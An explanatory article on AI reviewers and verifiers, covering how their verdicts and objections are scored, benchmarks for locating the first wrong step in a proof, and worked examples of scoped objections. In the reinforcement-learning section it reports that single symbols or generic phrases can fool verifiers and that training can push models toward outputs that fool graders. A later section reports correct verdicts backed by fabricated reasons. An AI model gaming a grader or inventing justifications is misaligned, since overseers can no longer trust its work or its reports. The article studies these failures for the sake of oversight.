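# Training AI Reviewers to Make Narrowly Scoped Objections

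## AI reviewers and the verdicts they give

An AI reviewer is a model that assesses a piece of work, such as a mathematical proof, a change to a computer program, a research paper, or an argument in philosophy. Most are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and many are general-purpose models that someone has asked for a review. A verifier is a reviewer that judges whether a proof or solution is valid, with or without giving reasons, and a critic is a reviewer that writes its objections in words. One model can do both jobs.

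A review can end in a blanket verdict, a judgment on the whole work that does not identify the claim or step it rests on. It can also consist of scoped objections, each of which names the claim or step in dispute (its target), the fault, what the fault affects and what the reviewer does not dispute. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of mathematical results by an internal model and withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A reader who learned only that the collection contained a mistake would have had reason to distrust all of it. Because the notice identified the fault and what it affected, readers could set three papers aside and treat the other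 719 as before.

### Where AI reviewers work

Many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them, as Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of recent preprints and search for explicit counterexamples. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found, though he acknowledges that errors in partly AI-generated papers may be harder for a model to find.

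AI review is routine in software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that reads every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) inside OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

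Scientific conferences and journals have moved more cautiously. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) ran the largest deployment so far at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labeled AI review alongside its human ones. The AI reviews did not give scores or recommend acceptance or rejection. In the most recent comparison of review quality, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) went further than earlier comparisons and found AI-written reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

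The least visible use of AI reviewers is in training other models. A model learning to solve problems produces far more attempts than people could grade, so developers use a verifier to grade them. The verifier's mistakes then affect the next model.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reward

Developers have two main ways to turn a general language model into a reviewer. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write examples of the output they want, such as a few thousand critiques of flawed answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce similar text when given a similar answer. Because the model learns by imitation, it seldom produces an objection that none of the people writing the examples could have thought of.

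Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, but no example answer. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a high reward more likely. The reward can come from an exact check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key. It can also come from a verifier or from people, as in the reinforcement learning from human feedback that helped produce ChatGPT, where trainers compare responses.

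Training adjusts a model only according to its reward, so a verifier rewarded for the right verdict earns the full amount even when the reason it gives is invented. Training can also push a model toward outputs that fool the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers used for rewards, cites experiments in which single symbols or generic opening phrases raised the average rate of accepting wrong answers to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, an older open model. The rate for OpenAI's o1 was 6.0%. If a grader returns only "correct" or "incorrect", developers have little to inspect when such problems occur. One remedy is a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the first one's objections are real and justify its verdict.

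### How to count right and wrong verdicts

In a hypothetical example, an AI reviewer reads 200 proofs, of which 100 are valid and 100 contain exactly one fault each. The reviewer states one objection whenever it rejects a proof, and an expert later checks whether that objection matches a real fault.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected for the real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid proofs | 90 | 10 | 0 |
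| 100 flawed proofs | 20 | 80 | 32 |

The reviewer accepts 90 of the 100 valid pieces of work, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 90%, with "valid" counted as the positive result. It rejects 80 of the 100 invalid pieces, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 80%. Overall, it gets 170 of 200 verdicts right, or 85%.

Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer that rejects everything has a perfect TNR and a TPR of zero. Real systems lean towards either rejecting or accepting. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check whether an AI agent has done its task properly. All were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, with TNRs from 79.2% to 96.3% and TPRs from 21.1% to 70.2%. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted none of the attempts to trick them, but they also accepted just 23% of the valid solutions. Models that judge an answer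 directly tend to make the opposite error and accept too much. *Checking the Checkers* cites one such verifier that produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected) on a set of mathematics problems.

Precision and recall can measure a reviewer's objections instead of its verdicts. Precision is then the share of its objections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that it finds. In the invented example, the reviewer raised 90 objections and 32 of them named a real fault, so precision is 36%. There were 100 faults to find, so recall is 32%. If the expert had looked only at verdicts and counted every rejection of a flawed proof as a success, the same reviewer would have had a precision of 89% and a recall of 80%. If none of its objections had named a real fault, the reviewer would have been useless to anyone who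 wanted to repair a proof, but its TPR, TNR and 85% score would have been the same.

Some papers compute precision over acceptances rather than rejections. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct, which is 90 out of 110 in the table, or 82%. This definition suits the paper's purpose of working out how often the final answer will be right if a model keeps producing solutions until a verifier accepts one. Precision also depends on how much of the work under review is flawed. If the same reviewer sees 1,000 proofs of which only 50 are flawed, at the same rates it will reject 40 flawed proofs and 95 valid ones. Even on the generous count by verdicts, precision falls from 89% to 30%. An AI reviewer that performs well on a test set made up half of errors may therefore raise mostly false alarms when most of the work it sees is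 sound.

Recall is usually harder to establish than precision, because somebody has to know which faults the reviewer missed. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own paper, where the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of certain maps. Precision was therefore five out of five, but recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in those papers.

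How much precision to give up for more recall depends on who receives the objections. Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall in the reviewer that programmers see, reasoning that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They favored recall in the automated checks that supply rewards during training, since a false alarm there takes up no one's attention and the model may learn something bad from a missed error.

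### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The gap between the two ways of scoring in the table is plausible. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 64 pairs of functions, each pair containing a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. Two security experts read the models' explanations and found that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with claims that were fabricated or that nobody could verify from the code. Every model also called both versions vulnerable in about a third of the pairs or more. A model that does this is right about the flawed version, but its verdict is little evidence that it found the flaw.

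The paper's worked example shows how a wrong explanation can mislead a programmer even when the verdict is correct. A short function removes an entry from a cache, frees its memory, and then writes the entry's name to a log, which requires reading the freed memory. The model correctly reported this use-after-free error but misidentified its cause. Apparently because of an outdated comment, it said that an earlier helper function had freed the memory, and so blamed a harmless line. A programmer who trusted the explanation would have changed that line and left the bug in place. A second model, assigned to judge the first one's explanation, was misled by the same comment.

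Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, found the same split in other subjects. They collected worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. They scored models separately on the verdict and on whether the error a model described matched the expert's. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but well behind them at describing the error. All three models are old by now, so the scores matter less than the difference between the two abilities.

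These results matter particularly for the oversight of AI. As AI systems take on work that their overseers could not do themselves, the overseers come to depend on other models to check it. If a reviewing model gives only a verdict, they have to trust that model too. A stated reason gives them something smaller to check. For example, they can often check whether one line of a proof follows from the line before it, even when they can't check the whole proof. Recchia and colleagues also argue that a method that reaches correct verdicts without finding the true faults may be relying on shortcuts, and that there is little reason to be confident these will keep working on harder problems.

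A true objection can also mislead if it's unclear how serious the objection is. In Gehrunger's study, the model found some kind of counterexample for 64% of the 656 earlier papers. Most of these counterexamples showed gaps in the literal wording or errors that were simple to fix, and only the 6% already mentioned required the author to rework a central claim. A verifier that answered only "contains an error" would have been right about nearly two thirds of the papers, but the answer would have been of little use. Survey respondents at AAAI-26 rated the AI reviews above the human ones for identifying technical errors, but also judged them more likely to overemphasize minor issues.

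### The first trained critics

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, researchers were already studying the gap between judging an answer and explaining the judgment. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used supervised fine-tuning to teach OpenAI's language models to write critiques of summaries. In a typical task, the model had to give the setting of a story. Its summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

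People who saw eight of the critiques next to a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When a summary contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, assisted readers found it 45% of the time and unassisted readers 27%. The writers of these misleading summaries judged a similar share of critiques valid in both groups, 71% with assistance and 73% without, so the extra objections were not just noise.

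The paper's more lasting contribution is a way to measure whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. The researchers had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them using two methods. The first used the model's own yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer contained flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person assessed whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the answer with the better assessment was chosen. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model's judgments contain information about quality that its critiques leave out.

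For summaries, the first method picked better answers than the second, even though a human checked each critique in the second method. The difference stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Among four artificial tasks with exact answers, the first method also did better on a logic puzzle, but it did worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

OpenAI's summary, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), took the gap to mean that models detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate." Saunders and colleagues also raise a less flattering explanation: a model might recognize the style of a particular human writer whose summaries tend to be poor, and mark an answer down without detecting any flaw in it. If the model has detected a flaw, better training might get it to state that flaw. But if it has only recognized the writer's style, it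 has no flaw to report, and demanding one would encourage it to make one up.

Those models learned by imitation alone. Later critics, beginning with OpenAI's CriticGPT in 2024, added reinforcement learning, and today's reviewers are far more capable. The 2022 experiments raised the question of whether training can produce a reviewer that finds the flawed step and marks the limits of its objection, and this question has become more important as reviewers have improved. Checking whether a reviewer does this is at least as hard as training it to. A verdict can often be scored against an answer key, but scoring a reason takes an expert who knows where the fault lies, and Recchia and colleagues note that such labels are expensive for long pieces of reasoning. None of the measures defined so far scores the part of an objection that states what the reviewer accepts.

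## What a narrowly scoped objection contains

A narrowly scoped objection has four parts: the target, the fault, the fault's effect on the conclusion, and what the reviewer does not dispute.

### A false step in the proof of a true theorem

Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. An author offers this proof:

1. n³ − n factors as (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive integers.
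2. One of the three factors is divisible by 3.
3. Exactly one of the three factors is even.
4. The product is therefore divisible by both 3 and 2, and so by 6.

Step 3 is false. At n = 3 the factors are 2, 3 and 4, and two of them are even. A reviewer that gives a blanket verdict would write "The proof is incorrect." By a strict standard that is accurate, but the author learns neither where to look nor whether the theorem is in danger. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, contrast objections that give an arguer hardly any clue how to respond with objections that convey what made the critic doubtful. A scoped objection to the same proof could read:

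> Step 3 states that exactly one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is even. This is false at n = 3, where the factors are 2, 3 and 4. The theorem still holds, because Step 4 needs only one even factor, and either n or n + 1 is always even. Replacing "exactly one" with "at least one" repairs the proof. The factorization, the divisibility by 3 and the final inference are correct.

The objection here targets a reason the author gave. An objection can also target the link between the reasons and the conclusion, which Krabbe and van Laar call the connection premise in *The Ways Of Criticism* (2010). Suppose an author argues that any number divisible by 2 and by 4 must be divisible by 8. For the number 4, both reasons are true but the conclusion is false, so a reviewer should dispute the link rather than either reason.

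Sometimes an objection's target is a premise that the text never states. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, used a language model to rewrite 3,175 arguments, many of them AI-written, as explicit lists of premises with a conclusion. On average, about 41% of the premises in a reconstruction were implicit in the original. That figure probably includes some premises that only state that the reasons support the conclusion, since the method allows the model to add one. Even so, a reviewer of ordinary prose will often need to object to an unstated premise. The reviewer should spell out that premise so that an author who does not rely on it can say so.

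An objection has to state the fault specifically enough to check. "The parity argument lacks rigor" identifies the right step but doesn't tell the author what is wrong with it, whereas "the parity argument fails for n = 3" gives a counterexample. The counterexample is a witness, meaning evidence attached to an objection that lets someone else check it.

Reviewers also need to distinguish a false step from one that merely lacks support. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had an AI verifier classify every issue as either a critical error, which breaks the logical chain, or a justification gap, where the step may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. Step 3 fits neither category well. It is false, and Huang and Yang list factual errors as critical, but the chain holds once a weaker statement replaces it. They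 also found that an issue the verifier labeled critical was not always critical, though it almost always needed some revision.

In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts classified errors in proofs by their consequences. A fatal error invalidates the whole argument, while a recoverable error can be fixed with a small correction or added justification. The experts had to read past the first error because it does not always decide whether a proof is valid. One AI-written proof in the collection is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. A reviewer that stopped there would miss the fatal error in step 9, which treats the only candidate the calculation produced as the minimum without showing that a minimum exists.

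Under their labels, a proof counts as correct only if it has neither kind of error. The proof about n³ − n would therefore be labeled "incorrect", just like a proof beyond repair, and a reader could tell them apart only by the stated consequence. The grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets a higher bar for flagging a gap. The rest of the proof must depend on the step, and a competent reader must be unable to fill the gap by standard methods. Step 3 probably should not be flagged under this policy because, although step 4 depends on it, a competent reader could fix it in seconds.

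To state what remains after an objection, a reviewer has to know which steps depend on the faulty one. Huang and Yang instructed their verifier to skip the steps that rely on a critical error but still check any independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. After a justification gap, the verifier assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks whether everything else follows. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same rules. A verifier that follows them checks some steps, accepts others only on an assumption, and leaves others unexamined. If its review doesn't mention any of these steps, readers can't tell which are which.

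### A similar slip in the proof of a false theorem

Now suppose the author claims that 12 divides n³ − n for every integer n. The proof is almost the same, but in step 3 the author now says that two of the three factors are always even. The product would then be divisible by 4 as well as 3, and so by 12.

The author has again miscounted the even factors, but this time both the step and the theorem fail. At n = 2, the factors are 1, 2 and 3. Only one is even, and their product is 6, which is not divisible by 12. Rewording step 3 cannot make the theorem true as stated.

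Much of the proof still holds. If n is odd, then n − 1 and n + 1 are both even and the proof is sound. If n is even, n is the only even factor, so 12 divides the product (n − 1)n(n + 1) exactly when 4 divides n. In a full objection, the reviewer would accept the theorem for odd numbers and multiples of 4, and reject it for the remaining even numbers (2, 6, 10 and so on). The author could then publish a narrower theorem that is true.

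A reviewer also has to be careful about which counterexample it relies on. At n = 4 the factors are 3, 4 and 5, so step 3 is false again, but the product is 60, which is divisible by 12. A reviewer that had found only n = 4 would have shown that the proof fails. If it also claimed that the theorem was false, it would be correct, but its counterexample would not support the claim.

Lakatos (1963) named this difference in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, calling a counterexample local if it refutes a step in a proof and global if it refutes the theorem. An example can do both, as n = 2 does here. Lakatos presented the idea as a classroom dialogue about the formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron. To prove it, the teacher flattens the surface of the solid, divides it into triangles and removes them one at a time. The proof assumes that each removal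 also takes away either one edge, or two edges and a corner. A pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle takes away no edges or corners. The pupil's example is a cube, which satisfies the formula, so it refutes only that step of the proof. The teacher repairs the step by adding one word, so as to remove only *boundary* triangles.

The repair fails too, although this seems to be a clear example of a recoverable error. The pupil finds an order of removing boundary triangles that splits the network in two, and the removal that splits it takes away two edges and no corner. "Easily fixed" is a claim that can itself be wrong, so a reviewer that makes it should write out the fix and show that it works. Another pupil offers a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it. Here V − E + F is 4, so the formula fails, and so does a step of the proof.

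### Rebutting and undercutting

Outside mathematics, good reasons often support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways new information can defeat an argument based on such reasons. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises do not support the conclusion in the circumstances, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

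Pollock's example begins with someone who has seen many white swans and infers that all swans are white. Discovering a black swan rebuts the conclusion but gives no reason to doubt the earlier observations, so they belong to the undisputed remainder. Suppose instead that the only contrary evidence is that Herbert, an ornithologist, says not all swans are white. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts the argument from Herbert's testimony, but it does not show that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can still be right by accident.

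A reviewer that confuses the two finds a bad argument for a conclusion and reports that the conclusion is false. In the first example, it would wrongly tell the author that 6 does not always divide n³ − n. The mistake is easy to make, partly because "this is wrong" can refer to an argument or to its conclusion, and partly because the same observation can rebut one claim and only remove the support for another. The case n = 3 rebuts step 3 by showing that it is false, but it only removes the support for the theorem.

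The two kinds of objection also require different evidence. Krabbe and van Laar distinguish a strong denial, in which the critic commits to defending the opposite claim, from a weak denial, in which the critic expects only that the author will fail to make a convincing case. A strong denial carries a burden of proof, while a weak one requires only some explanation of the critic's doubts. If a paper concludes that a drug works based on a trial without a control group, a reviewer can object that the trial does not show this, but it would need evidence of its own to say that the drug does not work. In these terms, a reviewer overclaims when it makes a strong denial with only enough evidence for a weak one.

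A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake. If it knew that step 3 fails for n = 2 but wrote only that the step "needs more justification", it would lead the author to try to prove a false claim.

*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that Pollock's two categories omit some important ways of attacking an argument. Objecting that an argument is circular seems to be one. The conclusion of a circular argument may be true, and it follows from the premises because it is among them.

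### Faults with no single location

The best case against narrow objections starts with circular arguments. Every sentence in a circular argument may be true and every inference valid, so a reviewer that has to name the failing step can't find one. It might blame a sound step, list some small complaints instead, or let the argument pass. The same problem arises when a proof omits a case or establishes the wrong statement, and when an argument has many small weaknesses but no large one. If serious faults are often like this, training a reviewer to point at steps could make it worse at judging whole arguments, even if it gets better at catching slips.

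Some evidence supports this worry. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, accepted 112 flawed proofs. A quarter of these had an incomplete argument (14), answered a misreading of the problem (11) or were circular (3). These counts don't show how often the model missed each kind of fault, because they cover only the flawed proofs it accepted. The largest group, 51 proofs, contained unjustified leaps, which can usually be located at a specific point in the proof. Kong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current verifiers struggle with failures that require scrutiny of the whole argument.

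An objection can be narrow without being about a single line. It has to dispute only what the fault affects, which may be a relation between several lines or a claim that the author left out. Krabbe and van Laar treat circularity and inconsistency as charges against a chain of arguments, not against any one link.

A missing case is the easiest to handle. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a proof that divides functions into those that are always positive, always zero and always negative. The target is the unstated claim that these cases cover every function, and the witness is any function that changes sign, such as f(x) = x. The theorem is then unproved, but not refuted, for the omitted functions, and the three existing cases can stand. Gregory Currie, writing about Lakatos, describes a more general version, in which a theorem has a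 counterexample that refutes none of the stated premises. There must then be a hidden lemma, which the critic has to state.

An exact objection to circular reasoning identifies two places in the argument and the dependence between them. Suppose an author argues as follows that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. By the theorem, 6 divides (n + 1)³ − (n + 1). The difference between the two expressions is 3n(n + 1), which is also a multiple of 6 because either n or n + 1 is even. Therefore 6 divides n³ − n. Each statement is true and the inference is valid, but the author has used the theorem at n + 1 to prove it at n, without first proving it for any integer. The reviewer should point this out but accept the calculation of the difference, which is most of a correct proof. The author only has to check n = 0 and then work upwards and downwards from there by induction.

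A reviewer may accept every line of a proof and still object that it proves the wrong statement. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a separate category for proofs in which a model derives a conclusion but not the required one. Guo and colleagues cite an attempt to show that an infinite series converges by proving only that its terms shrink to zero. The reviewer should put the required statement next to the proved one and show that they differ. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shows the difference in this case, since its terms shrink to zero while its sum grows without limit. The reviewer can still accept the whole proof as a proof that the terms shrink to zero.

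Reviewers do not always have to agree on what type of fault they have found. In another proof described by Kong and colleagues, a model replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M and so left out the large negative values of x. One reviewer might call this a misread problem and another a missing case, but both objections are exact if they name the omitted values.

Accumulated weakness is harder, because each part of the argument may be good enough on its own. Suppose a historical argument needs ten premises, and a reviewer considers each of them 93% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. The reviewer should object that the argument needs all ten premises to be true at once, rather than call any one of them doubtful. This undercuts the argument without rebutting the conclusion, which might be true for other reasons. It also shows the author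 that raising each premise to 99% would bring the total to about 90%. The author is free to dispute the assumption that the premises are independent.

Pollock's discussion of the lottery paradox is an extreme case of a problem that can't be traced to a single belief. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, the reason to believe that a ticket will lose is equally strong for every ticket. Together, these beliefs contradict the fact that one ticket must win, but nothing singles out any one of them as the mistake. A reviewer that blamed the belief about ticket 417,203 would be inventing a fault. Pollock weakens every belief in the same way, holding that each ticket is very unlikely to win but that one should not conclude it will lose. An exact objection would likewise be about the whole set of beliefs.

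In other cases a reviewer has good reason to doubt a proof before finding an error in it. For example, a two-page proof of a conjecture that experts have failed to settle for a century is probably wrong. If the reviewer has a counterexample to the theorem, it can work through the proof with that example to find the step that fails, as step 3 above fails for n = 2. If it has only a suspicion, it should say that it doubts the conclusion but has not located an error. A review form with a field for the failing step therefore needs to allow the answer "not found".

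## Finding the step where an argument fails

The target of an objection is the easiest part to score. In the standard test, called error localization, a model receives a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and must answer either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the answers in two ways. Binary accuracy measures how often the model correctly judges whether a proof is valid. Exact accuracy also requires the right step number when the proof is invalid.

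Suppose a model reviews 20 solutions, of which ten are sound and ten contain an error.

| | Answers "correct" | Names the first wrong step | Names some other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sound solutions | 9 | – | 1 |
| 10 flawed solutions | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The model's verdict is right for nine sound solutions and nine flawed ones, so its binary accuracy is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its exact accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Even the lower figure overstates how well the model locates errors, because nine of the 14 successes are sound solutions with no error to locate. The model found the error in five of the ten flawed solutions.

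For this reason many papers score the two groups separately and combine them in a harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR). TPR is still the share of sound solutions that the model accepts, but TNR is now the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step. The example gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or 64%. A model that answered "correct" every time would score zero. Papers often call this number F1, although the usual F1 combines precision and recall.

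Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, separate the three kinds of mistake in the table: missing an error, rejecting a sound solution, and rejecting a flawed solution at the wrong step. They found that a stricter verifier misses fewer errors but rejects more sound solutions. It is less clear that strictness would help with the four solutions that the model already rejects, but at the wrong step.

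### How researchers labeled the steps

The first large set of step labels was made for training models, not testing them. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a team at OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a language model had written to 12,000 math problems. Labelers could mark an ambiguous step as neutral, leaving whoever used the data to decide how to treat it. The dataset, PRM800K, is named after the process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data came from a second phase, in which the team used its current PRM to pick out the most convincing wrong solutions, since labels on obvious mistakes would have been less useful.

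BIG-Bench Mistake followed later in 2023 as a test of whether models could find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Its five tasks include sorting words, multistep arithmetic and tracking objects as people swap them, so there is seldom doubt about where a solution went wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that language models of the time still did badly. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, however, its final answers improved on all five tasks. They concluded that models struggled mainly with finding mistakes rather than fixing them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with models that reason at length before answering, and found that these had begun to locate errors.

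*ProcessBench* (2024) moved the task to harder mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and human annotators marked the earliest error in each or confirmed that there was none. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those in the grade-school set and 51.8% of those in the hardest set, Omni-MATH. A developer who rewards only final answers would accept all of these flawed solutions, and so could not tell a reviewer that the reasoning had failed or where.

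Cheaper substitutes for human labels can mark errors that aren't in the argument. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes 152,005 step labels made without human annotators, using Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. When a judge read 47 proofs that an early version of the collection labeled incorrect, it found no error in 20 of them. Sometimes the mathematics was fine but the translation into Lean had failed. The researchers therefore removed every attempt whose first failure came from the translation. A reviewer trained on the unfiltered labels would have partly learned to report errors in correct proofs.

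### Right verdicts and wrong locations on hard proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Three leading models of 2025 wrote 200 solutions to these problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as incorrect. They also counted a step as incorrect if it asserted a result without enough support.

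Because every step has a label, the researchers could ask for the first error in two ways. They either asked the model for the number of the first incorrect step or had it judge every step and took the first one it rejected as its answer. The scores below are the harmonic means described above, in percent.

| Model | Verdict on the whole solution | First error, asked directly | First error, from judging every step |
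|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 63.9 | 45.2 | 33.6 |

Every model in the table was much better at reaching the right verdict on an argument than at locating its first error. The models also rank differently on the two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second on verdicts but falls behind the smaller gpt-oss-120B at locating the first error. A developer who chose a reviewer by its verdicts could easily pick one that is worse at locating errors.

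Judging every step helped the stronger models, probably because they had to inspect each step closely, but it hurt some of the weaker ones. Pandit and colleagues found that as models get weaker, they accept nearly everything, and their TNR falls toward zero. In one solution, an identity was stated as general but proved for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Letting a model reason longer improved its step judgments considerably, while taking a majority vote over many quick judgments barely helped.

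These models are more than a year old, and later ones are better at both tasks, but the gap has not closed. Wang and colleagues measured 88.3% binary accuracy and 72.3% exact accuracy for GPT-5.4 on a different set of olympiad-style proofs. Being good at mathematics does not close the gap either. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 seldom made reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors when checking other proofs.

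### Naming the error outside mathematics

FindTheFlaws, the collection by Recchia and colleagues that separates detecting an error from describing it, can be used to check whether the same gap appears in other subjects. For graduate-level science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions themselves. For medical questions chosen because models got them wrong, experts annotated errors that models had made on their own. In law, surgery and Lojban, they judged model-written answers one sentence at a time, and the researchers left out sentences on which the experts had no majority view.

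The table shows the best result by any tested model on each task. The verdict column gives an F1 score, and the next column gives the percentage of flawed items for which the model described the same error as the expert, so the two are not on quite the same scale.

| Material | Verdict (F1, %) | Error correctly described (%) | Baseline for describing the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 93.7 | 80.4 | 34.4 |
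| Graduate-level science | 79.9 | 69.1 | 78.5 |
| Questions applying theorems | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.5 |
| Arguments about Python programs | 97.0 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Contract and evidence law | 90.1 | 81.9 | 58.7 |
| Lojban | 90.3 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Surgery | 93.6 | 81.9 | 84.6 |

The baseline for medicine comes from a single clinician, whose descriptions often differed from those of the main annotator. For science and the theorem questions, it comes from OpenAI's o3, which received the correct solution alongside the flawed one. Even with that help, o3 named the same first error as the science experts only 78.5% of the time. Some of the missing points therefore reflect disagreement about which error comes first or how to describe it. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, which adds another source of error.

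In the hardest test in the collection, models critiqued reviews rather than solutions. Recchia and colleagues took arguments that correctly classified a Python program as right or wrong but did not correctly identify its errors, and asked models to explain what was wrong with each argument. The best model succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26.4%. On inspection, both models and people often missed subtle faults in arguments that reached the right conclusion. A meta-verifier's job is to find such faults. Low agreement among the experts suggests that the task is partly ambiguous, so the best model's score is only a rough guide to how often a meta-verifier would fail.

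### When the first error is the wrong target

Building a benchmark around finding the first error means assuming that this is the error worth reporting, which is often reasonable. Later steps may rest on the false one, and it can be unclear what it would mean for them to be right. Annotators also have only one thing to find. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compares the first error to the one a compiler reports when a program won't build, because other errors, of other types, may come after it.

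The assumption fails when a harmless slip comes before the fatal error. Suppose a field measures 30 m by 40 m. Someone wants to know whether 130 m of fencing will go around it and whether a 55 m rope will reach from corner to opposite corner. A model offers this solution:

1. The perimeter is 2 × (30 + 40) = 150 m.
2. The fencing is therefore too short.
3. By Pythagoras, the square of the diagonal is 30² + 40² = 2,500.
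4. The diagonal is therefore 60 m.
5. The rope is therefore too short.

Step 1 is wrong because the perimeter is 140 m, but 130 m of fencing is too short with either figure. The error in step 4 is more serious because it makes the second answer wrong. The diagonal is 50 m, so the rope is long enough. On exact accuracy, a reviewer that answers "step 1" gets full marks without noticing the serious error, while one that answers "step 4" gets none. The proof about the circle in the previous section has the same structure.

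Labeling rules handle this differently. *AutoPRM* (2024) asks annotators for the first "significant" error, which can be incorrect reasoning or a step that must be revised before the right solution can be reached, and then marks every later step incorrect. That rule would mark step 3 incorrect, although nothing is wrong with it. *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, so a solution can recover. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable, which leaves some room to ignore a slip like step 1. Two equally able reviewers could get different scores depending on which rule the annotators followed.

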